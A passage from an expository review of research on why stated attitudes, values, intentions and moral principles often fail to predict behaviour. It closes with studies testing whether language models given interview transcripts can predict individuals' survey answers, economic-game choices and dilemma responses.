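Some suspected that people had flattered themselves in their answers, so researchers tried disguised questionnaires and physical signs such as sweating palms. According to Ajzen and colleagues, few studies checked whether these methods predicted behaviour any better, and in those that did, direct questions worked better. Many of the disguised methods were unreliable, so self-flattery may still matter, but attempts to remove it did not close the gap between stated attitudes and behaviour.

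### The principle of compatibility

Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, offered a simpler explanation. They described both attitudes and acts by their target, action, context and time. Suppose Ruth is deciding whether to let a taxi app see where she is. The target is her location data, the action is sharing it with the app, the context is a ride home in an unfamiliar city, and the time is tonight. A general question about privacy specifies only a very broad target.

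The principle of compatibility is that an attitude predicts an act well only when both are measured at the same level of specificity. A more specific question therefore predicts better only if the behaviour is specific too. The same mismatch can occur with intentions. In a study of managers on a fitness programme, their intention to exercise over the next 12 months correlated at only 0.21 with how often they did one prescribed exercise, such as climbing stairs.

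In *Variables that moderate the attitude-behavior relation*, Davidson and Jaccard (1979) asked women about contraception at four levels of specificity and compared the answers with whether the women used the pill over the next two years.

| Attitude measured | What the question adds | Correlation with using the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Towards birth control | A broad target | 0.08 |
| Towards birth control pills | The exact target | 0.32 |
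| Towards using birth control pills | The action | 0.53 |
| Towards using birth control pills in the next two years | The time | 0.57 |

Answers to the first question barely predicted pill use. A woman can strongly favour birth control and not take the pill because she uses another method or wants a child. Prediction improved mostly when the question specified the pill and then the act of using it, while adding the time made little difference. This fits the review by Ajzen and Fishbein, who found strong relationships between attitudes and behaviour only when at least the target and the action matched.

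The best evidence comes from eight studies that varied only whether the attitude measured was general or specific to the act, because other differences between studies can distort comparisons across subjects. Kraus combined the eight studies in 1995 and found an average correlation of 0.54 between people's attitudes towards an act and whether they did it. The average correlation between general attitudes and the same acts was 0.13.

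One explanation for the difference is that people judge an act by everything they expect to follow from it. *Population psychology* describes a model in which the attitude towards an act is a sum over its expected consequences:

A = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + …

Here b is how likely the person thinks a consequence is, and a is how good or bad it would be. A second sum covers what other people would think of the act and how much the person wants to comply. In a survey of 270 married women in the American Midwest, the two sums together explained an average of 60% of the variance in intentions about three family planning decisions.

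Suppose Ruth rates a company knowing her location at −2, and is certain that both a taxi app and a weather app would pass it on. She thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the taxi driver would otherwise fail to find her, and rates avoiding that at +3. Her attitude towards sharing with the taxi app is −2 + 0.8 × 3 = +0.4, so she shares. The weather app offers only a slightly better forecast, which she rates at +1 and considers certain. Her attitude towards sharing with it is −2 + 1 = −1, so she refuses. She dislikes being tracked just as much in both cases, and a question about privacy would measure only that dislike. Her answer to a question about sharing her location with the taxi app could also reflect the benefit, if she thinks of it when she answers.

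An interviewer can better predict a person's choice by mentioning the alternative. Manstead and colleagues asked pregnant women how they felt about breastfeeding as opposed to bottle-feeding, and their answers correlated at 0.67 with how they fed their babies in the first six weeks.

These results call for caution because in many of the studies people reported their own behaviour, and they may have made those reports agree with the attitudes they had already expressed. The principle also takes a lot of work to apply. If an interviewer asked Ruth a fully matched question about each of forty permissions, she would make all forty decisions herself, and the model would have nothing left to infer.

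### Adding acts together

Researchers can also achieve compatibility by making the measure of behaviour as general as the attitude. Weigel and Newman (1976), in *Increasing Attitude-Behavior Correspondence by Broadening the Scope of the Behavioral Measure*, measured the environmental attitudes of 44 residents of a medium-sized town. Over the next eight months they gave each resident opportunities to help the environment in various ways. The average correlation between attitude and a single act was 0.29. When they combined the acts into one index, the correlation was 0.62. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for the second correlation is wide, from about 0.40 to 0.77.

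Combining acts, or aggregation, works because each act also depends on things unrelated to the attitude, such as the weather or a busy week. These influences partly cancel out over many acts, while the influence of the attitude accumulates. If each of n equally weighted acts has a correlation of r with the attitude, and the acts have an average correlation of c with one another, then the correlation between the attitude and their total is:

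R = r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)c)

With r = 0.29 and c = 0.15, for example, twelve acts are enough to give 0.62.

Fishbein and Ajzen had found the same pattern in 1974 when they asked people which of 100 religious behaviours they performed. Attitudes towards religion were usually poor predictors of any one behaviour, but they correlated between 0.61 and 0.71 with the total number performed. Thurstone, who developed one of the first attitude scales, had written in 1931 that two people with the same attitude may act on it in quite different ways. For example, one supporter of a church might give money and another might organize its picnic.

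A general value can therefore describe a person's overall behavior but fail to predict a particular decision. Suppose Ruth's interview is as informative about privacy as the residents' answers were about the environment. A model could then guess with about 71% accuracy whether she refuses more permissions than the average user, by the same bell-curve calculation. Its accuracy for any one permission would be about 59%, because aggregation makes only the total easier to predict. Developers who tested the model only on users' overall tendencies would overestimate how well it handles individual requests.

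General attitudes predict single acts better for some people than for others. Sivacek and Crano asked students about a proposal to make them pass a comprehensive exam before graduating, then recorded whether they signed a petition against it, whether they volunteered to help the campaign and how many hours they pledged. Attitudes correlated with these single actions at between 0.60 and 0.74 among the third of students with the most at stake, compared with between 0.24 and 0.42 among the third with the least. Attitudes also predict choices better when people have direct experience. In a study by Regan and Fazio, interest in different types of puzzle correlated at just over 0.50 with what people chose to play if they had already tried the puzzles, and at about 0.20 if they had only seen descriptions and already-solved examples. What Ruth says about an app she uses every day probably predicts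 her choices better than what she says about one she has only heard of.

### How well values predict conduct

Research on personal values shows the same difference between single acts and totals, with smaller correlations. Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, measured 19 values in 703 Polish adults and asked them how often they had done each of 209 everyday activities in the past year. Most correlations between values and activities were weak. Some of the stronger ones were unsurprising, such as 0.37 between valuing tradition and listening to religious programmes. But concern for equality, justice and the protection of all people correlated at only 0.05 with giving money to charity.

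When Skimina and colleagues combined the ten acts that correlated most strongly with each value in their sample, the combined acts' correlations with the values ranged from 0.25 to 0.45, with an average of 0.32. Even these are probably too high, because some of the correlations used to choose the acts will have been strong by chance.

The values most relevant to prosocial behaviour (acts that benefit others) and antisocial behaviour (acts that harm them) have modest effects. *Understanding prosocial and antisocial behaviours* (Joyal-Desmarais, Euh and colleagues, 2024) analysed two rounds of the World Values Survey, each with more than 70,000 people in over 50 countries. People who scored one standard deviation higher on socially focused values, such as doing good for society and behaving properly, were about 0.2 standard deviations less accepting of acts such as cheating on taxes or a man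 beating his wife. The survey measured attitudes towards antisocial acts, and the link between values and the acts themselves may well be weaker.

Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues measured prosocial behaviour by active membership of environmental and humanitarian organizations in the earlier round. Their estimate implies that in a country where 10% of people are active members, about 13% of people one standard deviation higher on socially focused values would be active members. That difference matters to a charity choosing where to advertise, but a model guessing whether a particular person is a member should guess no in both groups.

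In *Explorations in Reported Moral Behaviors, Values, and Moral Emotions in Four Countries*, people who put concern for others above self-interest did not report more prosocial behaviour. People who valued openness to change reported more good acts and more bad ones, perhaps because they do more in general or are more willing to report what they do.

A weak correlation across a population can also hide strong effects on individuals. *Personal Values and Pro-Social Behaviour in Strategic Interactions* (Lönnqvist, Wichardt and colleagues) distinguishes value-expressive acts, which mainly fit one value or several compatible ones, from value-ambivalent acts, which fit conflicting values. One person may volunteer out of concern for others and another to advance a career. If both motives are common, neither value will correlate strongly with volunteering, even though values influence both people.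 *Applying Personal Values to Unveil Motivations Underlying Behaviors*, a meta-analysis of prosocial and antisocial behaviour, therefore compares patterns across the whole set of values.

### When people do not do what they intended

Asking about the specific act removes only part of the gap between what people say and what they do. Ajzen and colleagues call the part explained by mismatched measures "evaluative inconsistency", as when someone favours privacy in general but shares one piece of data. In "literal inconsistency", people say they will do a specific thing and then don't do it. LaPiere's study is closer to literal inconsistency, because his letter asked establishments what they would do.

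Intentions predict behaviour fairly well on average. The mean correlations in several meta-analyses range from 0.45 to 0.62, and Sheeran combined them in 2002 to get an overall correlation of 0.53. Changing people's intentions has a smaller effect on what they do. In 47 experiments that strengthened intentions by an average of 0.66 standard deviations (SD), behaviour changed by an average of 0.36 SD.

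Intentions mostly fail to predict behavior when people intend to act and then don't. People who don't intend to exercise, use condoms or attend a cancer screening rarely do so. Among those who do intend to, 26% to 57% don't follow through. A model should therefore trust Ruth more when she says she won't bother to review her permissions than when she says she will do it this weekend.

Campbell's explanation was that people with moderately favourable attitudes express support but don't act on it, because saying is easier than doing. Ajzen, Brown and Carvajal tested this in 2004 by asking people to contribute to a scholarship fund, first hypothetically and then with real money. Some agreed to the hypothetical contribution but refused the real one. Their attitudes towards contributing were no less favourable than those of the people who agreed both times, so moderate attitudes can't explain every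 case. More recent studies of environmental behaviour, which rank acts by difficulty, give Campbell's idea more support.

Many people forget to do what they intend to do. Asking them to specify when, where and how they will act makes them much more likely to do it, with an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations across 94 samples. If an AI system could change Ruth's settings for her, she wouldn't have to remember to do it. But if the system only learned from her phone that she never changes them, it would mistake her forgetfulness for a preference to keep them as they are.

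Other people change their minds. In one study, students stated twice, five weeks apart, how much they intended to study over the winter vacation. The correlation between intended and actual studying was 0.58 for students whose intentions had stayed fairly stable and 0.08 for the others. In *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior*, Glasman and Albarracín combined experiments in which a total of 4,598 people formed attitudes towards something unfamiliar. These attitudes also predicted later behaviour better when they were stable and easy to recall, and when people had considered only one side of the matter. An interviewer who takes Ruth through the arguments for and against sharing her data might therefore get a more thoughtful answer that is less likely to last.

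### Why distance is not needed

None of these explanations requires people to think differently about distant things. The question that best predicted pill use was specific, even though it asked women about the next two years. Weigel and Newman measured general environmental attitudes, which predicted the total of many concrete acts well. If thinking in general terms had made the residents' answers unreliable, those answers would not have predicted the total so well.

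Intentions predict behaviour less well as time passes. In studies of condom use, the correlation was 0.60 after a month and 0.12 after a year. Construal level theory could explain some of this, since the earlier answers concern a more distant event. But people also have more time to change their minds, and the vacation study shows how much such changes matter even when everyone waits equally long. Ajzen and colleagues mention psychological distance as one of several influences on the link between attitudes and behaviour.

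Distance could still have an effect that these studies would miss. A correlation shows whether people who express more concern also act on it more, but it stays the same if everyone overstates their concern by the same amount. A model might use an interview about ideals to rank users correctly by how much they value privacy, and still choose settings that are too strict for all of them. To detect that, researchers would have to measure what people ask for and what they choose on the same scale, and compare the averages as well as the rankings.

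## Moral questions asked in general and in particular

Experimental philosophers, who use surveys and experiments to study the judgments that philosophy relies on, have found that many people who accept a principle reject it in a particular case. Participants only have to answer questions, so forgetfulness and lack of effort can't explain this conflict the way they can explain why people don't carry out their intentions.

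### Responsibility when every decision has a prior cause

Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, asked students at the University of Utah to imagine two universes. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including every decision. If John has French fries for lunch there, he had to choose them, given the past. In Universe B, human decisions are the one exception. More than 90% of the students thought our own universe was more like B.

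Some students were then asked whether anyone in Universe A could be "fully morally responsible" for what they do, and 86% said no. Other students read about Bill, a man in Universe A who burns down his house with his wife and three children inside to be with his secretary. Of these students, 72% said Bill was fully morally responsible for killing his family.

These two questions differ in more than concreteness. The general question is about whether full responsibility is possible, while the other is about whether Bill is in fact fully responsible. Bill's story is also long enough that a reader might forget which universe he lives in. Nichols and Knobe therefore tried a one-sentence version in which Bill stabs his family, and asked whether it was possible that he was fully responsible. Half the students said yes, compared with 14% for the general question.

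### Higher pay for unearned talent

Many political philosophers hold that people can't deserve more than others through brute luck, meaning luck that doesn't come from a gamble they chose to take. John Rawls, for example, wrote that nobody deserves their natural endowments. Freiman and Nichols, in *Is Desert in the Details?*, tested whether other people agree.

One group read only that some people "make more money than others solely because they have genetic advantages". A second group read about Amy and Beth, who both want to be professional jazz singers and practise equally hard. Beth's genes give her a better vocal range and articulation, so she sings more impressively, attracts bigger audiences and earns more. A third group read a similar story about two jugglers, Al and Bill. Everyone rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that the luckier people deserved the extra money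 and that it was fair for them to get it.

| Who earns more | Deserves it (average) | Fair (average) |
|---|---|---|
| "Some people" | 2.78 | 2.72 |
| Beth, the jazz singer | 4.57 | 4.71 |
| Bill, the juggler | 4.86 | 5.50 |

Freiman and Nichols report averages rather than percentages, so it is unclear how many people took each side. The averages for Beth are only slightly above the midpoint, which suggests mild acceptance of her higher pay.

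The experiments were also small, so the direction of their results is more trustworthy than the size of the effects. The comparison between "some people" and the singers involved 32 participants, and the reported statistics imply an effect of about d = 0.9 on desert. The founding experiment of construal level theory had the same number of participants and a similar effect, which nearly vanished in the multilab replication. The jugglers don't provide an independent check, because Freiman and Nichols compared them with the same "some people" group. Nichols and Knobe's first experiment had 41 participants, according to the encyclopedia entry *Experimental Philosophy* (Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen, 2026). Knobe now argues, in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, that the field's early studies made such judgments look less stable than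 later data suggest.

### Why the pattern looks like a paradox

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong calls this pattern the abstract/concrete paradox. Mandelbaum and Ripley (2012), in *Explaining the Abstract/Concrete Paradoxes in Moral Psychology*, explain that it is a paradox because the judgments are inconsistent. Most people think that nobody can be responsible for a certain kind of action, but most also think that a particular person, Bill, is responsible for an action of that kind.

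Each student answered only one of the two questions, so no student gave contradictory answers. But Nichols and Knobe assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views. If 86% of people would deny that anyone in Universe A can be responsible, and 72% would say that Bill is, then at least 58% (86 + 72 − 100) would do both when asked separately. For the one-sentence version, the minimum is 36%. Mandelbaum and Ripley expect the conflict to shrink if the same person answers both questions, because people like to appear consistent, but an interviewer who asks only about principles would never discover the conflict.

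The jazz singers are a less clear case of contradiction. People given the general statement learn only that genes explain the difference in pay. The story adds that both women work equally hard, that Beth sings better, and that audiences prefer to hear her. The phrase "genetic advantages" might make people think of someone who earns more for being tall or good-looking, and they could consistently object to that while accepting Beth's higher pay. In *The Abstract/Concrete Paradox in Moral Psychology*, Reuter (2012) argues more broadly that studies of the paradox have mixed together several distinct phenomena, and that the conflicts they report are only apparent.

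### Emotion, competence and broken norms

One explanation is that emotion distorts the concrete answer. Nichols and Knobe suggest that most people hold a theory that implies nobody in Universe A is responsible, but are too outraged by Bill's crime to apply it. To test this, they asked students about two particular men, one who rapes a stranger and one who cheats on his taxes. The table shows how many students thought it possible that each man was fully responsible.

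| Crime | In Universe A | In Universe B |
|---|---|---|
| Rape | 64% | 95% |
| Tax cheating | 23% | 89% |

The tax cheat is just as concrete as the rapist, but the figure for him in Universe A is not far above the 14% for people in general. This suggests that concreteness has little effect without emotion. Small and Loewenstein found in 2005 that people can get angrier at a wrongdoer even when they identify him only by a number on a slip of paper. Players in a money game could penalize someone who had kept money instead of giving it to the group. They chose harsher penalties if they had already drawn that person's number, although they never learned who it was.

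However, Cova and colleagues gave Nichols and Knobe's questions to patients with a form of dementia that severely blunts emotion. Mandelbaum and Ripley report that the patients answered no differently from healthy people, which is hard to explain if emotion causes the pattern. The jazz singers are also a problem for this account, because nobody in their story does anything wrong that could cause outrage. Readers might admire Beth, but they might also feel sorry for Amy, which should make Beth's higher pay seem less fair. And people rated unequal pay fairest for the jugglers, who seem unlikely to arouse strong feelings.

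A second explanation is that concrete cases engage people's real competence. People often judge what a particular person deserves but rarely discuss principles of desert. Freiman and Nichols compare this to grammar. Many English speakers would probably accept a rule that a name must come before any pronoun that refers to it, but they would also accept "Before he went to the dance, John greased his hair", which breaks the rule. Linguists trust the judgment about the sentence and ignore the one about the rule. By the same reasoning, people's answers about Beth are better evidence of their views on desert than their answers about "some people".

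This fits the singers fairly well, since most people have opinions about what performers should earn. It fits the tax cheat badly, because he is a particular person doing an ordinary thing, and most students still applied the principle to him. It also doesn't explain why details should favour Beth and not Amy. Mandelbaum and Ripley make a similar objection to Sinnott-Armstrong's own explanation, that abstract and concrete questions engage different mental systems, much like those for remembering facts and episodes. If concreteness itself made people seem more responsible, a woman vividly described buttering bread should seem more responsible than someone described only as a murderer.

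Mandelbaum and Ripley propose instead that people unconsciously believe that whenever someone or something breaks a norm, an agent is responsible. The general question about Universe A mentions no broken norm, so people apply their theory. Bill's crime creates a conflict between the theory and the belief. This conflict is unpleasant, and people resolve it by giving up the theory because they hold it less firmly. Patients with blunted emotions can still notice a broken norm, so this account can explain their answers.

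It explains the singers less well, because Beth breaks no rule. Mandelbaum and Ripley use "norm" to include anything people expect, and count a large donation to an orphanage as a departure from one, so exceptional singing might qualify. But that would only make Beth responsible for her singing, without showing that she deserves more money for it. The evidence that good deeds make people seem more responsible is also weak. In a study by Nahmias, Coates and Kvaran, people did not hold a man who gave to an orphanage significantly more responsible than the inhabitants of his world in general.

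### Principles that tolerate exceptions

Lerner and Leslie (2013), in *Generics, Generalism, and Reflective Equilibrium*, offer an explanation based on how people understand general statements. "Ducks lay eggs" is true even though male ducks don't lay eggs, and "Snakes are venomous" is true even though only about 15% of snake species are. Such statements are generics, generalizations that allow exceptions without specifying how many or which. A single male duck, however, makes the universal statement "All ducks lay eggs" false. Lerner and Leslie argue that moral principles such as "Lying is wrong" are usually generics. Someone can sincerely say that lying is wrong and also think it right to lie to a murderer about where his intended victim is.

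On this account, the people who answered the general question about pay may have meant that genetic advantages don't usually make people deserve more money. Beth, who works hard and sings well, could be an exception. The two answers would then be consistent, and there would be no need to decide whether emotion or abstraction had distorted one of them. A model that misinterpreted the principle as "Nobody ever deserves more because of genetic advantages" would wrongly predict that these people object to Beth's pay.

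Nichols and Knobe's question is harder to interpret as a generic, because someone who says that responsibility is impossible in Universe A rules out every exception. But Lerner and Leslie describe experiments where people accepted false universal statements, apparently because the corresponding generics were true. Participants accepted statements such as "All tigers have stripes", where most members of the group have the feature, 78% of the time, and statements such as "All lions have manes", where only a minority do, 51% of the time. Many of them knew about the exceptions, since in 40% of trials people accepted a statement of this second kind and then correctly answered that only one sex has the feature. When they answered the factual question first, they still accepted the false statement in 19% of trials.

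The students may therefore have endorsed a stricter principle than they believed. If so, their answer to the general question does conflict with their answer about Bill, but it overstates their view. For the same reason, an interviewer shouldn't assume that someone who says "always" or "never" means it literally.

Listeners can add to the problem by hearing a generic as stronger than the speaker's evidence for it. In experiments by Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman, people tended to accept the statement "Lorches have dangerous feathers" when told that 30% of lorches, an invented animal, had them. But most people who were given only the statement estimated that 100% of lorches had them. Suppose Ruth says "Apps shouldn't know where I am", thinking of the many apps that have no use for her location. A model that took this to mean all apps could block the taxi app as well.

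The evidence that people treat moral principles this way is indirect. The experiments with false universals were about animals and objects. Lerner and Leslie extend the results to morality by arguing that people see wrongness as part of what lying is, much as they see stripes as part of what a tiger is. They also cite an experiment by Van Bavel and colleagues, in which people were quicker and more willing to say that an act should be required or prohibited "without exception" after judging it morally than after judging it practically or by how pleasant it was. Lerner and Leslie take this as a sign that people generalize readily from moral judgments, but it could also mean that people intend some moral principles to have no exceptions. *Moral Principles as Generics*, a later defence of the view, accepts that some principles regularly allow exceptions and others apparently allow none.

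A model therefore can't treat every principle as loose either. To find out what someone means, an interviewer could suggest a possible exception, such as Beth. The number and pattern of exceptions matter too. An albino raven doesn't refute "Ravens are black", but the discovery of many black swans in Australia refuted "Swans are white". Ruth's principle can still hold if she shares her location with one taxi app, but it describes her poorly if she shares it with most of her apps.

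Lerner and Leslie conclude that when a principle conflicts with a judgment about a case, philosophers should usually trust the judgment, unless they have a reason to suspect it, such as self-interest. Whether an AI system should do the same is a separate question.

### From written dilemmas to real ones

The reader has nothing at stake in judging Beth's pay. Some psychologists have compared what people say they would do in a dilemma with what they do when they believe the consequences are real.

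In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012) used a task called "Pain versus Gain", in which people could benefit themselves by harming someone else. Some faced the choice for real and others only imagined it. The researchers expected people in a separate survey to predict that real stakes would make participants more reluctant to harm others, but they expected the experiment to show the opposite. Participants did harm others for money more readily when the choice was real.

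Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, gave participants a set of written dilemmas based on the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to sacrifice one person to save several others. Later, participants chose between giving an electric shock to one mouse and letting five other mice receive it. The shock was fake, but they didn't know that. Their answers to the written dilemmas did not predict what they did.

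Another group read about the mouse dilemma and said what they would do. They were twice as likely as people who faced the real choice to decide against shocking the single mouse. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations*, people attend more to outcomes, and less to absolute moral principles, when the choice is real.

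Written answers in the mouse experiment were therefore a poor guide both to individuals' choices and to the average choice. But each participant faced only one version, so the experiment did not test whether a person's answer about the mice predicts that same person's choice.

Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, point out that Bostyn and colleagues didn't ask people whether shocking the mouse was morally right, so the results can't show that anyone acted against their own judgment of that act. In earlier research, Colman and colleagues let people intervene in an on-screen animation to change which children in Uganda lost meals, and recorded both what people did and what they thought was right. Colman and colleagues think moral judgments probably do predict behaviour.

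The principle of compatibility raises a similar doubt. The written dilemmas measured a general willingness to sacrifice one for many, but the experiment compared it with a single act involving animals, so the correlation should be low even if people would do exactly what they say. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, a reply to their critics, Bostyn and Roets (2019) report a correlation of about 0.21 between the written dilemmas and answers to the imagined mouse dilemma. By the bell-curve calculation used earlier, this is enough to guess correctly about 57% of the time which half of the scale someone falls in. But the same mismatch applied to the real mice, where the researchers found no association. They had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15, so they could have missed a weaker one.

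Among people who pressed the button to shock the single mouse, those who had favoured sacrificing one for many in their written answers pressed it faster and expressed less doubt and discomfort, according to the British Psychological Society's *Psychology's favourite moral thought experiment doesn't predict real-world behaviour*. A model with access to such answers might predict someone's comfort with a decision better than the decision itself.

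Written dilemmas predicted behavior better in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, a later experiment with human victims. Participants chose between letting two people receive painful shocks and shocking a third person instead. All three were working with the researchers. Answers to traditional written dilemmas moderately predicted these choices, perhaps because both the dilemmas and the experiment involved harm to people. Physical closeness to the potential victims had no significant effect, which fits the weak results for psychological distance in the multilab replication.

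Written dilemmas don't have one simple bias that a developer can correct. In both the money experiment and the mouse experiment, people were more willing to cause harm when the choice was real, but in the money experiment they gained money by it, while in the mouse experiment they spared more animals. A model trained on the mouse experiment to predict that people care more about outcomes when choices are real could be badly wrong about people who stand to profit.

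A single real choice also doesn't reliably predict what someone will do next. The participants with human victims faced their dilemma twice, and about a third switched the second time, mainly to spread the harm more equally. A model that predicted everyone would repeat their first choice would have been wrong about these people, although many of them were acting on a value they could have held throughout. A written dilemma that mentions no earlier round gives people no chance to express that value.

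## Predicting a person's decisions from an interview

Most people have no long record of decisions to give an AI system, so developers who want a model to act for a particular person often start with an interview. Several companies already sell digital twins built this way, which are language models given extensive data about one real person to predict that person's responses. Interviews clearly help these models predict attitudes on subjects the interview covers, but they have added little or nothing when researchers asked the models to predict choices about money or answers to moral dilemmas.

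### From transcript to prediction

A person answers interview questions aloud or in writing. A developer puts the transcript into a language model's prompt, followed by a new question, its possible answers and an instruction to reply as the person would. The model usually wasn't trained on anything about the person, so it relies on the transcript and its general knowledge of people. Researchers ask the person the same questions and count how often the model's answers match the person's.

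A match rate means little by itself. If 60% of people give the same answer to a question, a model can be right 60% of the time without reading any interview. Researchers compare the result with the majority baseline, the accuracy reached by predicting the most common answer for everyone. They also test the same model with only a person's age, sex and similar facts, or with no information. Some studies ask people the same questions again later, because a model is unlikely to match people's original answers more often than their own later answers do.

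### Attitudes and economic games

In the largest study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. An AI interviewer read out 99 questions from an existing study of American life, starting with a request for the person's life story, and added an average of 82 follow-up questions of its own. Each participant gave about 6,500 words of answers. In 2026 the researchers revised and retitled the paper and repeated the predictions with Claude Opus 5.5.

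They then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes and circumstances, and played five economic games for real money. In one game, a person divides $5 between themselves and another participant. In another, four people each decide how much of $4 to put into a common pot, which the researchers double and share equally. Two weeks later, the participants repeated everything except the interview.

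The table shows the share of survey answers predicted correctly. For the games, it shows the average distance between predicted and actual choices on a scale from 0 to 1, so lower is better.

| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Error in the games |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.39 |
| Most common answer (survey) or average choice (games) | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.27 |
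| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

On the survey, the interview added ten percentage points to the majority baseline, half the distance between that baseline and people's own consistency. The first version of the paper gave a figure of 85%, which *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains was a share of people's own consistency, not a raw rate of agreement. The equivalent figure is now 69.4 / 79.5, or about 87%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the majority baseline scores about 75% on the same scale.

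In the games, the interview didn't help. No version of the model predicted choices reliably better than the average choice did. There was still room for improvement, though less than on the survey, since even people's own earlier choices missed their later ones by 0.21.

Part of the reason is what people talked about in their interviews. Park and colleagues had a model check 200 participants' interviews for stated or implied answers to each question. It found them for 70% of survey questions about facts and behaviour, but for only 24% of those about social and moral attitudes. Nobody said how they would play the games, and the model found some basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases. Yet on survey questions where the model found no stated or implied answer, predictions from the interview were about five points more accurate than predictions from demographics. Interviews seem to reveal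 something general about people's attitudes that does not help predict how they play the games.

The model also tended to predict choices that would earn the player the most money, and more information about the person did not correct this. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how those values "translate into behavior under different material and reputational incentives". That would be a value-action gap, but their data can't confirm it, because the games also differed from the survey in subject and format and had real stakes, and any of these differences could explain the result. Three of the researchers have since co-founded a company that develops such simulations, so their disappointing result is easier to trust than the same result from a rival.

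Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, object that the interview covered many of the same areas of life as the survey, so some of the gain may come from people having already given the answer. Park and colleagues had anticipated part of this and removed 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated interview questions. Including them raises accuracy by only about three points. The remaining overlap is more an example of the principle of compatibility than a flaw in the study. An interview that touches on religion, work and family should predict answers about those topics better than it predicts how someone will divide $5.

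### An hour of interview and 25 dilemmas

Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, studied decisions that involve conflicting values. A language model interviewed 46 adults in writing for about an hour each. It asked each person ten main questions covering ten fixed areas, including trade-offs, compromise, fears and personal boundaries. It then asked three to five follow-ups about unclear or revealing answers and wrote a summary of the person. The researchers instructed the model to ask for concrete stories, so the interviews covered more than people's ideals.

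The participants then answered 25 questions about short everyday scenarios, such as how to respond to a friend who keeps cancelling plans. Su and colleagues adapted the scenarios from known experiments on fairness, patience, moral conflict and similar subjects. Most questions offered three or four courses of action, seven used a five-point scale, and one required a ranking. None had a correct answer. GPT-5 predicted each person's answers from different parts of the interview.

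| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common answer among the other participants | 0.407 |
| Full transcript | 0.400 |
| Ten main questions only | 0.395 |
| No information about the person | 0.392 |
| Interviewer's summary | 0.388 |

Random guessing would score about 0.25, so the model could partly predict how people in general respond to these scenarios. The interview did not detectably improve its predictions of how a particular person would respond. An open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, did slightly worse with the full transcript (0.357) than with no information (0.372), though this difference could be due to chance.

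The sample of 46 people is small, but large enough to rule out a big improvement on these questions for people like these. The 95% confidence interval for the benefit of the full transcript runs from −0.024 to +0.041. At the upper end, which the study can't rule out, an hour of interview would give the model about one more correct answer in 25. The results also differed between the two groups that the researchers recruited a year apart, though neither group alone is strong evidence. In the first group of 20, the model did better without the interview (0.427 against 0.399), and in the second group of 26 it did better with it (0.402 against 0.365).

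A more serious gap is that nobody answered the dilemmas twice. Park and colleagues knew how often people repeated their own answers, but Su and colleagues don't, so we can't tell how much higher than 0.40 any model could have scored. There are signs that the answers were unstable. The 25 questions included five pairs that posed the same trade-off in different forms, and people took the same side in both only 33% of the time. Some of this inconsistency comes from the format, because a few options had no counterpart in the other question. But if people were partly making up their minds on the spot, they had no settled view for an interview to elicit.

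The dilemmas were also hypothetical. Participants risked nothing by choosing a generous or principled answer, and the experiments with shocks and money described earlier suggest that some would choose differently if the stakes were real. The study therefore shows how well an interview predicts what people say they would do in a specific situation, which should be easier than predicting what they actually do.

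### Why the predictions failed

A prediction can be wrong because the person never said anything useful, or because the model missed or misunderstood what they said. Su and colleagues tried to tell these cases apart with two audits by Claude Opus 5.5. The audits covered the 17 multiple-choice questions, where 453 of the 782 predictions made from full transcripts were wrong.

In the first audit, the auditor saw the transcript, the person's answer, the model's answer and the model's explanation. For each error, the auditor looked for a passage that would help a careful reader tell the person's choice from the alternatives. If there was one, the auditor checked whether the model had cited it. If the model had cited it, the auditor decided whether the model had failed to combine several parts of the interview or had drawn the wrong conclusion from a relevant passage.

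| Reason for the error | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence separating the person's choice from the others | 385 | 85.0% |
| The model did not cite the evidence | 17 | 3.8% |
| The model did not combine evidence from several answers | 20 | 4.4% |
| The model drew the wrong conclusion from relevant evidence | 31 | 6.8% |

An auditor that has seen the answer can easily find support for it. This auditor found useful evidence behind 63% of a sample of 60 correct predictions, compared with 15% of the wrong ones. In the second audit, it therefore saw only the transcript and the question. For each of the 782 cases, it recorded whether the person had said anything relevant to the decision and, if so, which option that favoured.

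It found relevant evidence in 404 cases, or 52%. In those cases, the option the evidence favoured matched the person's own answer 35% of the time. Random guessing would be right between 25% and 33% of the time, so the evidence was slightly informative. But the most common answer among other participants was a better predictor, matching the person's answer 48.3% of the time in the same cases.

Some of the 385 errors must be cases where the interview was misleading, rather than just lacking relevant evidence, which the figure of 85% does not show. GPT-5 was wrong in about 230 of the 404 cases where the second audit found relevant evidence, yet the first audit found usable evidence behind only 68 errors. In at least 160 or so errors, then, the person had said something relevant that the first audit did not count. The instructions for the first audit explain much of this difference, because they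 required the auditor to treat a passage that supported the model's wrong answer as no evidence.

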